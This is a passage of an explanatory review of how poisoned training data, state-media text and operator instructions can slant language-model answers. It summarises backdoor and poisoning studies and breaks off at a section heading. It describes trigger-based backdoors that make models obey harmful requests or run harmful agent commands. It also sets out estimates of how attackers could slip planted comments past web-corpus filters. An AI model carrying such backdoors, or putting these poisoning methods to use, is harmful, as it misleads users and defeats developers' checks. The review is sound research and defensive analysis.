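# Poisoned training data and imposed viewpoints in large language models, and whether they change what users believe

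## How a viewpoint can get into a language model and reach its users

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a huge collection of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek run on LLMs. Millions of people now ask them questions, including political ones, that they would once have typed into a search engine. The answers depend on the text the model learned from and on rules its operator adds afterwards, so anyone who can change either may be able to change the answers. A model has a slant when its answers consistently favour one side of a contested question.

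In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a model in Chinese, "Is China an autocracy?", and it answered that China was. After further training on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, the same model answered that "China is a democratic country". The worry is that a government, a company or a propagandist could make a similar change to a chatbot without its users knowing, and that the users would come to believe the new answer.

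### The three links

For a language model to change what users believe, something must first shape the model, the answers that ordinary users get must shift as a result, and the users' beliefs must shift with those answers. Each step can fail even when the one before it succeeds. Planted text can enter a training collection without changing the model's behaviour, which is why Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, first estimated how much planted text would get in and then ran a separate experiment on its effects. A person who reads a slanted answer may disbelieve it or soon forget it.

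Evidence for one link is therefore not evidence for the next. Finding state propaganda in training data does not prove that it persuades anyone. If a chatbot told to argue one side changes people's minds in an experiment, that does not prove that any chatbot on the market argues that side.

The effect also shrinks at each step that only partly succeeds. Suppose planted text changes a model's answer in one of every 10 conversations on a topic, and one in 20 people who read a changed answer comes to agree with it. Then one in 200 people who ask about the topic changes their mind, which is still 5,000 people out of a million.

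### From training data to answer

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web. What those documents say about China's government strongly influences what the model writes about it. Anyone who publishes on the web can contribute to such a collection. Graf and colleagues describe an attacker who has no access to the developer and posts automated comments on other people's web pages, hoping that some get through the developer's filters. Many training collections draw on the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl, so one campaign could reach several companies' models and everyone who uses them. The effect would vary with the language of the question, because a model tends to draw more heavily on Chinese text when the question is in Chinese. Outsiders would have trouble noticing,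 because the collections are too large for people to read and companies seldom disclose exactly what is in theirs. The effects of pretraining are also the hardest to undo. Waight and colleagues point to research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the effect of particular documents without damaging the model. The sure remedy, training a new model from scratch, is very expensive.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers and ratings of answers. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model scores answers and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well. If raters prefer a hedged reply about China to a flat "yes", the model will tend to give hedged replies. The developer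 controls this stage, and a government can influence it by regulating the developer. The effect extends to everyone who uses the model, including the customers of other businesses that build on it.

Developers publish some of what they train for. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits the company rewards when training its model Claude, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. The training examples usually stay private, and even someone who read them carefully might miss what they teach. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports instilling beliefs with example replies, at most 1.2% of which contained words naming the belief. Post-training can also shape behaviour question by question. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026)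 followed 30 families of open models through training and found that which questions a model gives way on when a user pushes back is mostly settled during post-training. A developer can redo post-training without repeating pretraining, so a mistake made there is easier to fix than one made in pretraining.

Once a model is in use, its operator can steer it with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users usually do not see. Adding one sentence that tells the model to describe China's political system in Beijing's preferred terms could change the answer for everyone on that service from their next conversation, and deleting the sentence would reverse the change. Operators' instructions have already changed chatbots' answers in this way, most famously with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Outsiders learn of such an instruction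 only if the operator publishes the prompt, someone extracts it, or the answers become odd enough to attract attention.

Anthropic publishes the prompt for its own Claude.ai service. OpenAI instead promises, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), never to use system messages in ChatGPT "to intentionally compromise objectivity". Neither the published prompt nor the promise covers products that other businesses build on the same models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks instructions from OpenAI first, from outside developers second and from users third, so developers have wide freedom within OpenAI's limits. Anthropic likewise lets these businesses configure Claude to reflect their own values.

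Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages or other documents from outside the training data while answering. A model can answer the question about China without looking anything up, but questions about current affairs often need a search. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests in which two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the US midterm elections. At this stage, both the people who publish the pages and the people who run the search system that ranks them can slant the answer. Their best opportunity is a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate the results. A planted page can affect only the users whose questions bring it up.

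Users can inspect the web search stage better than any other, since chatbots often list their sources. But the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, warns that citing propaganda outlets makes them look authoritative. The operator can block a bad site without changing the model, but tests of the model alone will miss such sites. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection.

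Some assistants keep notes on past chats and feed them into later ones. A user who complained in March about Western coverage of China might get a gentler answer in April. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) studies a related effect, which is how far answers move when a prompt reveals the user's opinion but asks only for general information. In these cases the user influences the answers, probably without meaning to, but the operator could do it on purpose. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, describe assistants that remember conversations and adapt to the user's mood, which gives commercial or political actors a subtle means of influence. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but acknowledges that a system that learns someone's values and weak points could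 tailor its persuasion to that person. Memory is very hard to study from outside because it affects one user at a time, and a researcher with a fresh account won't see the answers that user saw. Some products let users wipe the memory, but users would first have to suspect that it was affecting their answers.

An output filter may check the finished answer and withhold it. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that work from fixed lists and others that use a classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. The operator sets the filter, sometimes because the law requires it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. The filter applies to everyone who uses the service, but not to someone who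 downloads an openly released model and runs it on their own computer. Users can often tell that an answer is missing, but not which rule removed it. The operator can switch the filter off immediately if the law permits.

A deployment constraint is a limit or instruction that an operator or a law imposes through post-training, the system prompt or a filter. Outsiders can have difficulty telling such a constraint from an effect of the training data. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's home region influences its training text, the languages it supports and its moderation rules all at once.

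### Poisoning, inheritance and instruction

Two models can give the same slanted answer for different reasons. One possible reason is that outsiders have influenced a model they do not control, through data poisoning or LLM grooming. Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. LLM grooming means publishing masses of web text so that language models learn or retrieve it and repeat its claims. Researchers have suspected the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, of grooming.

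A model can also pick up a viewpoint that nobody tried to put there. When a government scripts the news for its own citizens and keeps critics out of print, it changes the text on the web in that country's language, which developers then collect for training. Waight and colleagues use "state-coordinated media" for news text that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet publishes it. They consider the mechanism similar to poisoning, except that it does not require intent. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, though they expect attempts in future. A news item from Princeton SPIA (2026), Princeton University's school of public affairs, describes state phrasing that passes through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like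 ordinary web text. Blocking official sites would miss those copies.

Instruction comes from whoever controls the model, or from a state with power over them. It can be open, as when a company publishes its rules, or hidden. The remedies for poisoning, inheritance and hidden instruction differ. Poisoning calls for filtering data better and trying to find the culprit. Inheritance has no culprit the developer can reach, so the remedy is to find more text from other sources or correct the slant in post-training. The obvious remedy for hidden instruction is disclosure, which would not fix poisoning or inheritance.

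### The forms a slanted answer can take

A slanted answer about China might contain a false claim that a reader can check, for instance that Chinese voters choose their president in a contested election. Selective emphasis is harder to catch. An answer could describe the National People's Congress and local consultation at length and leave out the ban on opposition parties, and every sentence would still be accurate. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias even when each fact is correct. *DeepSeek for healthcare* records a clear example, in which the Chinese model DeepSeek was asked about the government's past failings in public health and recommended focusing on "positive achievements".

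A model's refusals create a slant if it refuses questions that embarrass one side and answers those that embarrass the other. Nobody can see that pattern from a single conversation, and a refusal gives the user no claim to check. Readers can at least recognize an openly stated opinion ("I think China is an autocracy") and discount it.

The categories overlap. Political scientists usually call a country democratic if voters can remove the government in competitive elections, and by that test "China is a democratic country" is false. The retrained model's answer relied on the official notion of "people's democracy", which sets a different test. People can disagree about whether the answer is a falsehood or a partisan choice of definition.

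### Why "neutral" has no agreed definition

Nobody has been able to define the neutral answer from which slant could be measured. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarises the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and held that neutrality of effect was impossible. A developer could be neutral in procedure, applying the same rules to every document, and neutral in aim, having no wish to help the Chinese government. Its model's answers in Chinese could still favour that government because state text is so plentiful, so the effect would not be neutral.

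Fisher and colleagues add that the midpoint between left and right is also a political position, and that saying nothing tends to favour the stronger side. Following another philosopher, Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and compare ways of approximating it, all of which have drawbacks. Refusing to answer doesn't help someone who wanted to know. Setting out every reasonable view requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable, and can make a weak case look stronger than it is.

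Working definitions of political bias differ. Anthropic wants opposing viewpoints to receive equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis, and also says that no agreed definition of political bias exists. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) asks for truthfulness and forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments, unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them. An answer could meet one standard and fail the other. If a user asks whether China is an autocracy, "yes, it is an autocracy" might satisfy a strict reading of truthfulness, but equal depth would seem to require a full statement of Beijing's case for calling itself a democracy.

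### Audits, judges and standard deviations

Researchers partly avoid this difficulty by comparing answers, for example between two languages, two models, or one model before and after a change. A difference shows that something affected the answers, regardless of which answer is fair. Researchers usually use an audit, which puts a fixed set of questions to a deployed model and scores the answers. An audit covers only the second link, and only for the questions, settings and date of the test.

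Reading thousands of answers is slow, so many audits use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models. When Anthropic had models from two companies grade the same pairs of answers for even-handedness, the models agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

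Experiments on people usually report attitude changes in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people's answers vary. If opinions on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25 points, a shift of 0.2 SD is 5 points. If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the middle of the population to above about 58% of it.

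## Training experiments: what planted text does to a model

Researchers test whether planted text can give a model a slant by planting some themselves. They train one model on a collection that contains a known amount of planted text, train a second model of the same design on the same collection without it, and ask both the same questions. Because only the planted text differs, any difference in the models' answers must come from that text or from chance variation between training runs.

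Training a model from scratch is expensive, so some researchers train a finished model further, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state news. Planted text influences a model more easily this way, because no ordinary text follows to dilute it.

Researchers usually state the amount of planted text as a share of the training tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. Researchers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The models they trained from scratch for this research had between 65 million and 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

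### From spin to poisoned pretraining

*Spinning Language Models* (2021), by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, describes a model that does its task correctly while promoting a viewpoint. Their example is a program that summarises articles accurately but makes the summary positive whenever the article mentions a certain politician. This is possible because an article has many correct summaries, some of them flattering. It wouldn't work for a task with a single right answer. The politician's name is a trigger, an input that sets off the planted behaviour, and it appears in ordinary articles without the attacker adding it. An earlier version, *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), distinguishes this from training a model on biased text. Their method used a second model to check the sentiment of the output, so it suits an attacker who controls the training rather than one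 who can only publish web pages.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, gave the attacker much less power. The attacker could only add text to the pretraining data, and the developer then turned the model into a chatbot using clean data. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens planted, and tried four attacks. Three used a secret trigger phrase meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or obey harmful requests. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, had no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the targeted topic.

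To test belief manipulation, the researchers chose 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons. For the factual ones, they always promoted the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. They planted short dialogues in which an assistant gave the answer they wanted. They then tested the models on new wordings of each question and checked whether the planted answer or its opposite had the higher probability.

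After post-training, the poisoned chatbots still favoured the planted answers more often than clean chatbots did, for both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model produced the false claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California, with wrong areas for both. The attacks that caused gibberish or repeated instructions also persisted, but safety training overwrote the attempt to make the model obey harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues also found persistence at 0.001%, a hundredth of the original dose, but they tested only the gibberish attack at that level, so their evidence on beliefs is limited to the 0.1% dose.

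### Getting planted text into a web corpus

A dose of 0.1% is a lot of text for an outsider to place. Zhang and colleagues thought it practical because of Wikipedia. They cited an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of it, and since Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the collection they used, that would come to about 0.27% of everything. Newer collections may be less exposed. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a more recent open collection, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. (One figure counts text and the other documents, so the comparison is rough.)

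Graf and colleagues looked instead at public comments, and estimated the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen web page ends with planted text in the training data. They split that chance into three parts:

- The page must have comments. They found some on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages sampled from Common Crawl.
- The planted comment must remain when software reduces the page to plain text. That happened 71.9% of the time.
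- The page must pass the developer's filters. Only 5.5% did.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. To avoid spamming real websites, Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments with their own text in saved copies of pages, so they never tested the first step on live sites. That step is probably the weakest part of the estimate. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them without an account, and a saved copy doesn't show whether a site blocks automated posting. They note that 0.13% of the pages in Common Crawl would outnumber the Wikipedia pages in Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that number.

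The filters assess whole pages on features such as length, repetition, language and general quality. They removed nearly 95% of the pages with planted comments that reached them, but not because of the planted text, since only slightly more pages (7.2%) survived with their original comments. A false claim in decent English gets through if the page is otherwise acceptable. When Graf and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the comments over several rounds to get more pages past the filters, the survival rate did not significantly improve, presumably because the comments had little effect on whether a page passed.

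Some developers also have a language model rephrase web text before training on it, to improve the prose. This removes strange text much more reliably than opinions. After rephrasing, planted gibberish remained in only 1.2% of documents, while a claim that one brand is better than another remained in 65.3%. Any defence that relies on detecting strange text will have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues had already predicted that fluent English claims would get past most filters.

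Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately, treat pages with open comment forms as riskier, and compare older and newer copies of a page to spot text that strangers have added. They did not measure how well these defenses would work. Planting text in automated advertisements would rarely work, because the advertisements load separately from the page around them and their text almost never enters a crawl.

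### What planted comparisons did to the models

To test how such comments affect a model trained on them, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with planted text at doses of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. They reused three comparisons from Zhang and colleagues: Citroen against Renault, Boeing against Airbus, and Pfizer against Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short texts favouring the first company on grounds such as safety or cost, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing.

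The planted texts came in three formats. One looked like a chat transcript with the speakers labelled "User" and "Assistant", another used "Q" and "A", and the third had no labels. A developer can easily search for chat labels, but an unlabelled question and answer looks like any other forum post.

In a forced-choice test, the researchers took a sentence favouring Citroen, swapped the names so that it favoured Renault, and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. A model that favoured neither brand would score about 50%. This table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than their clean twins in the transcript format, averaged over the three pairs.

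| Parameters | Before post-training: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After post-training: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

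Before post-training, even the smallest dose raised the largest model from 52.5% to 63.7%, and at the highest dose all three formats worked about equally well. Post-training on clean examples removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the largest. Unlabelled text, the hardest format to filter, had no measurable effect on the largest model after post-training.

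Graf and colleagues describe the shift as clear both before and after post-training, which overstates the evidence for the two largest models. In those models, the highest dose left a smaller effect than the middle one, which makes little sense unless differences of this size are mostly noise, and each score averages over just 60 test comparisons. All 15 differences after post-training are positive, so some effect probably remained. But a lean of 54% instead of 51% is a small effect for a propaganda campaign across the web.

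More recently, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relation with model size in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a rule that a model acting as an agent on a user's computer should run a harmful command when it meets a trigger. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, then put them through three stages of clean post-training. Afterward, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest (0.6 billion). Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose usually worked better than imitation chat transcripts, so searching the training data for chat labels would not have stopped the attack.

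The trigger may explain the difference. Post-training includes many ordinary questions but not a trigger the developer doesn't know about, so it has little chance to overwrite the planted response. But the trigger can't fully explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues found that preferences planted without one lasted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used different post-training data from Graf and colleagues, and nobody has yet compared the two recipes directly, so it is too early to conclude that large models are resistant to planted opinions.

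### Planted facts

In *Layer of Truth* (2026, first appeared October 2025), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka tested whether a model can lose a fact it has already learned. They further trained finished Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on a small corpus that covered only 52 well-known facts. Each fact had a plausible false alternative, such as that the rubber object in hockey is a ball or that the fastest animal is the tiger. The statements were written in several styles, from encyclopedia entries to social media posts.

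Their doses of 10%, 50%, 90% and 100% are shares of this small corpus and bear no relation to shares of the web. At 50%, half of what a model read about hockey in this training said "puck" and half said "ball". With one false statement in ten, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they did so 27–33% of the time, and at 90% and above more than 55%. (The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% upwards, which the detailed results don't support.)

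A model would keep giving the right answer through a long stretch of training, then switch to the false one within a few checkpoints, the saved copies that researchers test along the way. It rarely became uncertain in between, and the share of unclear answers stayed about level as the dose rose. A developer who tested a model halfway through an update could therefore find nothing wrong, even if the finished model went on to give a false answer. When Churina and colleagues asked in Russian about claims they had planted in English, correct answers also declined, but more replies were unclear and fewer repeated the planted claim than when they asked in English.

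Some of this looks like damage to the models. Scores on a test of everyday reasoning fell sharply in all the poisoned models, including those with the lowest dose, although scores on tests of truthfulness and safe behaviour barely changed. Early in training, the models could justify a false answer coherently, but later they kept the false answer and gave repeated text and fragments as reasons. A company would be unlikely to release a model in that state. The corpus was also extreme, since a real update would mix the false statements with a great deal of unrelated text, and the models received no post-training afterwards.

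Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical articles in The Pile, a widely used training collection, and trained models from scratch. Their main runs used a 1.3-billion-parameter model and doses of 0.5% and 1%. They also trained larger, 4-billion-parameter models on about 105 billion tokens. They had the models complete unfinished phrases about a disease, drug or vaccine, and people reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages for harm. This test is closer to real use than a forced choice between two sentences, although the models were text predictors that had not been trained as assistants.

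The researchers then reduced the share of misinformation in the training data to see where the harm would stop. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the result for vaccines. When one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) were misinformation, which took 2,000 articles, harmful content rose by 4.8%. The rise is modest. More than 7% of the answers at that level contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot, but a good deal of the harm was there without poisoning, since small models trained on web text already make many medical errors.

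Developers should be more worried that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, including medical exams. Those tests measure whether a model can pick the right option, and a model can do that while still giving bad advice elsewhere. Alber and colleagues therefore built a check that looks up each medical claim in a model's output in a database of known relations between diseases and treatments. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and that 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The method depends on having such a database, which nobody could compile for a question like whether China is a democracy.

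### The 250 documents

The best-known result in this field comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Following common practice, they gave the larger models more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to each training set. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

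The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Because the result was the same despite the smaller share, Souly and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs a roughly constant number of documents, however large the training set.

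The same pattern appeared with a trigger that switched the model from English to German. It also held in post-training, where planted examples taught a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of planted examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The 250 documents taught the models only to write nonsense after a phrase that no user would type by accident. They did not change the models' answers about politics, medicine or anything else, and the attack would have counted as a failure if they had. People still often cite this work as if 250 web pages could change a model's opinions. Anthropic wrote of "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" and said it was unclear whether larger models or more complex behaviours would follow the same rule. Press accounts were less precise. For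 example, Nolan (2025), in Fortune, mentioned the trigger phrase but wrote that a few files could teach a model to behave in "unexpected or harmful ways".

Teaching a model to produce gibberish after a trigger is also unusually easy. The trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so only the planted documents show what should follow it. A planted claim about Renault or the Chinese government has to compete with all the other training text on the subject.

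Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish would persist after post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that it could when poisoned text made up 0.001% or more of the training data, but even 0.001% is six times the share that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training data. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching attack.

### A fixed number or a fixed share?

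Larger training sets protect a model only if the effect of planted text depends on its share of the data. If the effect depends on the number of planted documents, a larger set offers no protection and gives the attacker more places to put them. The number of documents in a given share equals the share times the size of the corpus, divided by the average document length. In a corpus of one trillion tokens, 0.001% is 10 million tokens. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, so about 6,000 of them would make up that share. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so it would take about 200,000.

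| Dose in a trillion-token corpus | Planted tokens | As documents of 1,680 tokens | As comments of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 billion | 595,000 | 20 million |
| 0.01% | 100 million | 60,000 | 2 million |
| 0.001% | 10 million | 6,000 | 200,000 |
| 250 documents (about 0.00004%) | 420,000 | 250 | 8,400 |

So the two rules can differ by a factor of 24 at the lowest dose in these belief and medical experiments, and by more than 2,000 at the highest. With a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, both factors would be ten times as large.

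Whether this changes the practical conclusion depends on what limits the attacker, and the cost of writing does not. Alber and colleagues calculated that poisoning a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, assuming that the poison must make up a fixed share of the training data. If a fixed number of articles is enough, the 2,000 from their own experiment would do. They estimated that all 40,000 would cost less than $100, so an attacker could afford either.

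If each web page an attacker tries has a 0.13% chance of entering the corpus with the planted text, placing 250 documents would take about 190,000 pages, and placing 6,000 would take about 4.6 million. One determined person might manage 190,000 pages, but 4.6 million seems more likely to require an organisation, perhaps one that already publishes in bulk, as the Pravda network does.

Graf and colleagues use the lower kind of estimate, a target of 250 documents, and conclude that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages. But that target comes from the gibberish experiment, whose documents are far longer than the comments in Graf and colleagues' study. Matching the same volume of text would take about 8,400 comments, which would mean trying around 6.5 million pages. Neither experiment shows whether a short comment has as much effect as a long document. Anthropic says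 about its own result that an attacker who could guarantee getting one planted page into the training data could make that page longer.

For triggered gibberish, the evidence for a fixed number is strong. For preferences, the results of Graf and colleagues allow a rough check, because they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. At a planted share of 0.01%, their 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and its score rose by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, their 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000, and its score rose by 11.1. Nearly equal amounts of planted text therefore had similar effects, although the shares differed tenfold. When the share stayed at 0.001%, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, while the planted text grew from 26,000 tokens to 520,000.

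Before post-training, the amount of planted text predicts the shift in preference much better than its share of the training data does, at least in this range of sizes. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. About 420,000 tokens of planted text, roughly the amount in the well-known 250 documents, can shift a model by something like 10 points on one narrow comparison before post-training. After post-training, the pattern disappears, and neither the amount nor the share predicts much in the larger models. Training on trillions of tokens may therefore protect models less than developers once hoped, and post-training may protect them more.

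### What small models and tidy tests leave open

Commercial chatbots run on much larger models and learn from far more text. The experiments give conflicting results on whether larger models would be affected more or less, so extrapolating from 1.3 or even 13 billion parameters is guesswork. Zhang and colleagues also stopped training at about 5% of the full run for the models they copied. Post-training in these studies was brief compared with a company's. Graf and colleagues used only the safety and chat portions of one public dataset. A longer programme might erase more of the planted preference, or it might leave the preference unchanged if none of the added examples dealt with the subject.

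The planted texts were more uniform than real propaganda. Graf and colleagues had 40 texts for each comparison, so each must have appeared roughly 26,000 times to fill a 0.1% dose for their largest model. A real campaign would vary its wording, which could make the claim harder to filter and might help the model apply it to new questions. It would also face opponents, whereas nobody was publishing rebuttals to the planted claims about Citroen.

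The targets were also narrower than a political outlook. They were things like a preference for one carmaker or the claim that a hockey puck is a ball, whereas a political outlook would have to show up in answers to thousands of questions that the attacker never wrote. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's flattering summaries come closer, but in that work the attacker controlled the training.

The way researchers measure the attack also makes it look more effective than it is. They knew what they had planted and asked about exactly that, often by comparing the probabilities the model gave to two prewritten sentences. A chatbot's user gets one freely written answer. A model that slightly favours "Citroen is safer" may still reply that both brands make safe cars, and the user would never see that preference. Alber and colleagues are the exception, since they had people read what the models wrote.

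Nearly all of this research is about English. Graf and colleagues expect planted text to make up a larger share in languages with little writing on the web, but their filters kept only English pages.

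## Tracing state media from training data to chatbot answers

Researchers invented the text they planted in the poisoning experiments, but governments have been putting real propaganda on the web for years, in many languages. Waight and colleagues investigated whether it already affects commercial chatbots. They could not see the training data of commercial models or retrain them, so they ran six linked studies. They looked for Chinese state text in an open training collection and for traces of it in commercial models, trained an open model on it, and compared the answers that commercial models give in different languages. They accept that each result could have an innocent explanation, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results as a whole.

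### State text in a Chinese web collection

To recognise state text, the researchers needed known examples. They started with about 530,000 articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. Chinese newspapers, including commercial ones, had published these articles between 2012 and 2022. The researchers added nearly 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that carries officially approved content and teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

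Waight and colleagues compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. For each pair of documents, they counted the five-word sequences and calculated the cosine similarity, which runs from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions). If two documents each contain 100 different five-word sequences and share 20 of them, the similarity is 20 / (√100 × √100), or 0.2. They treated a similarity of 0.2 or higher as a match. Two research assistants checked pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, either from one document to the other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

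About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection, matched state text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched about as often as the average document.

Most of the matching pages shared passages with state media but also contained other text, so the state's share of the words is smaller than its share of the documents. Still, 1.64% looks large beside the 0.1% of poisoned data that Zhang and colleagues used to change their models' answers about mountains and products, though their figure was a share of a whole corpus and this one covers a single language.

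Only 12% of the matching documents came from a government or news site on the researchers' list, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would keep the other 88%. The ten sites that supplied the most documents included those of a biotech company and a machinery maker, and one for reading novels. Waight and colleagues think that stock official phrases mostly spread across the Chinese web on their own, and that crawlers also pick up newspapers that have to print government scripts.

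In Good Authority, the researchers wrote that state news is 41 times as common in such a collection as Chinese-language Wikipedia. That ratio is too high because it includes state text copied to other sites, but Wikipedia text only from Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers measured both by matching text, the ratio fell to about 12.

### Phrases that commercial models can finish

Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows how closely their training collections resemble CulturaX. But a language model can sometimes reproduce text that appeared many times in its training data. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and about 1,000 typical of the other text. They gave five models from the two companies the first half of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase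 as memorised if the number of single-character edits needed to turn the continuation into the real ending was less than 40% of the length of the longer of the two.

The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. One phrase that a model completed perfectly lists Xi Jinping Thought, the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds". The ordinary phrases were a demanding comparison, because many were boilerplate, such as the web portal Sina's disclaimer about the views in articles it republishes.

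Official Chinese is so formulaic that a model might guess the end of a phrase without having seen it. To test this, the researchers searched about 9.5 million web documents for the different endings that follow each opening. They computed the entropy of the endings, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of cases with a given ending. Entropy is zero if only one ending occurs. The median was 0.84 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the ordinary ones, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. When the researchers halved the permitted number of edits, about half of the memorised phrases still counted as memorised.

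They also tested the models on random three-sentence passages from scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. At least one model could finish 37 of about 6,500. Several of these are condolence messages from Xi, which are weaker evidence because they follow a formula. Others contain details that are hard to guess. Given the opening of a 2015 report on an interest rate cut, GPT-4 supplied the new lending rate (5.1%) and the new deposit rate (2.25%) in nearly the original words.

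A model's ability to recite a text is good evidence that it was trained on that text, but little evidence of whether the text changes what the model tells people about Chinese politics. To test that, the researchers had to train a model themselves.

### What scripted news did to an open model

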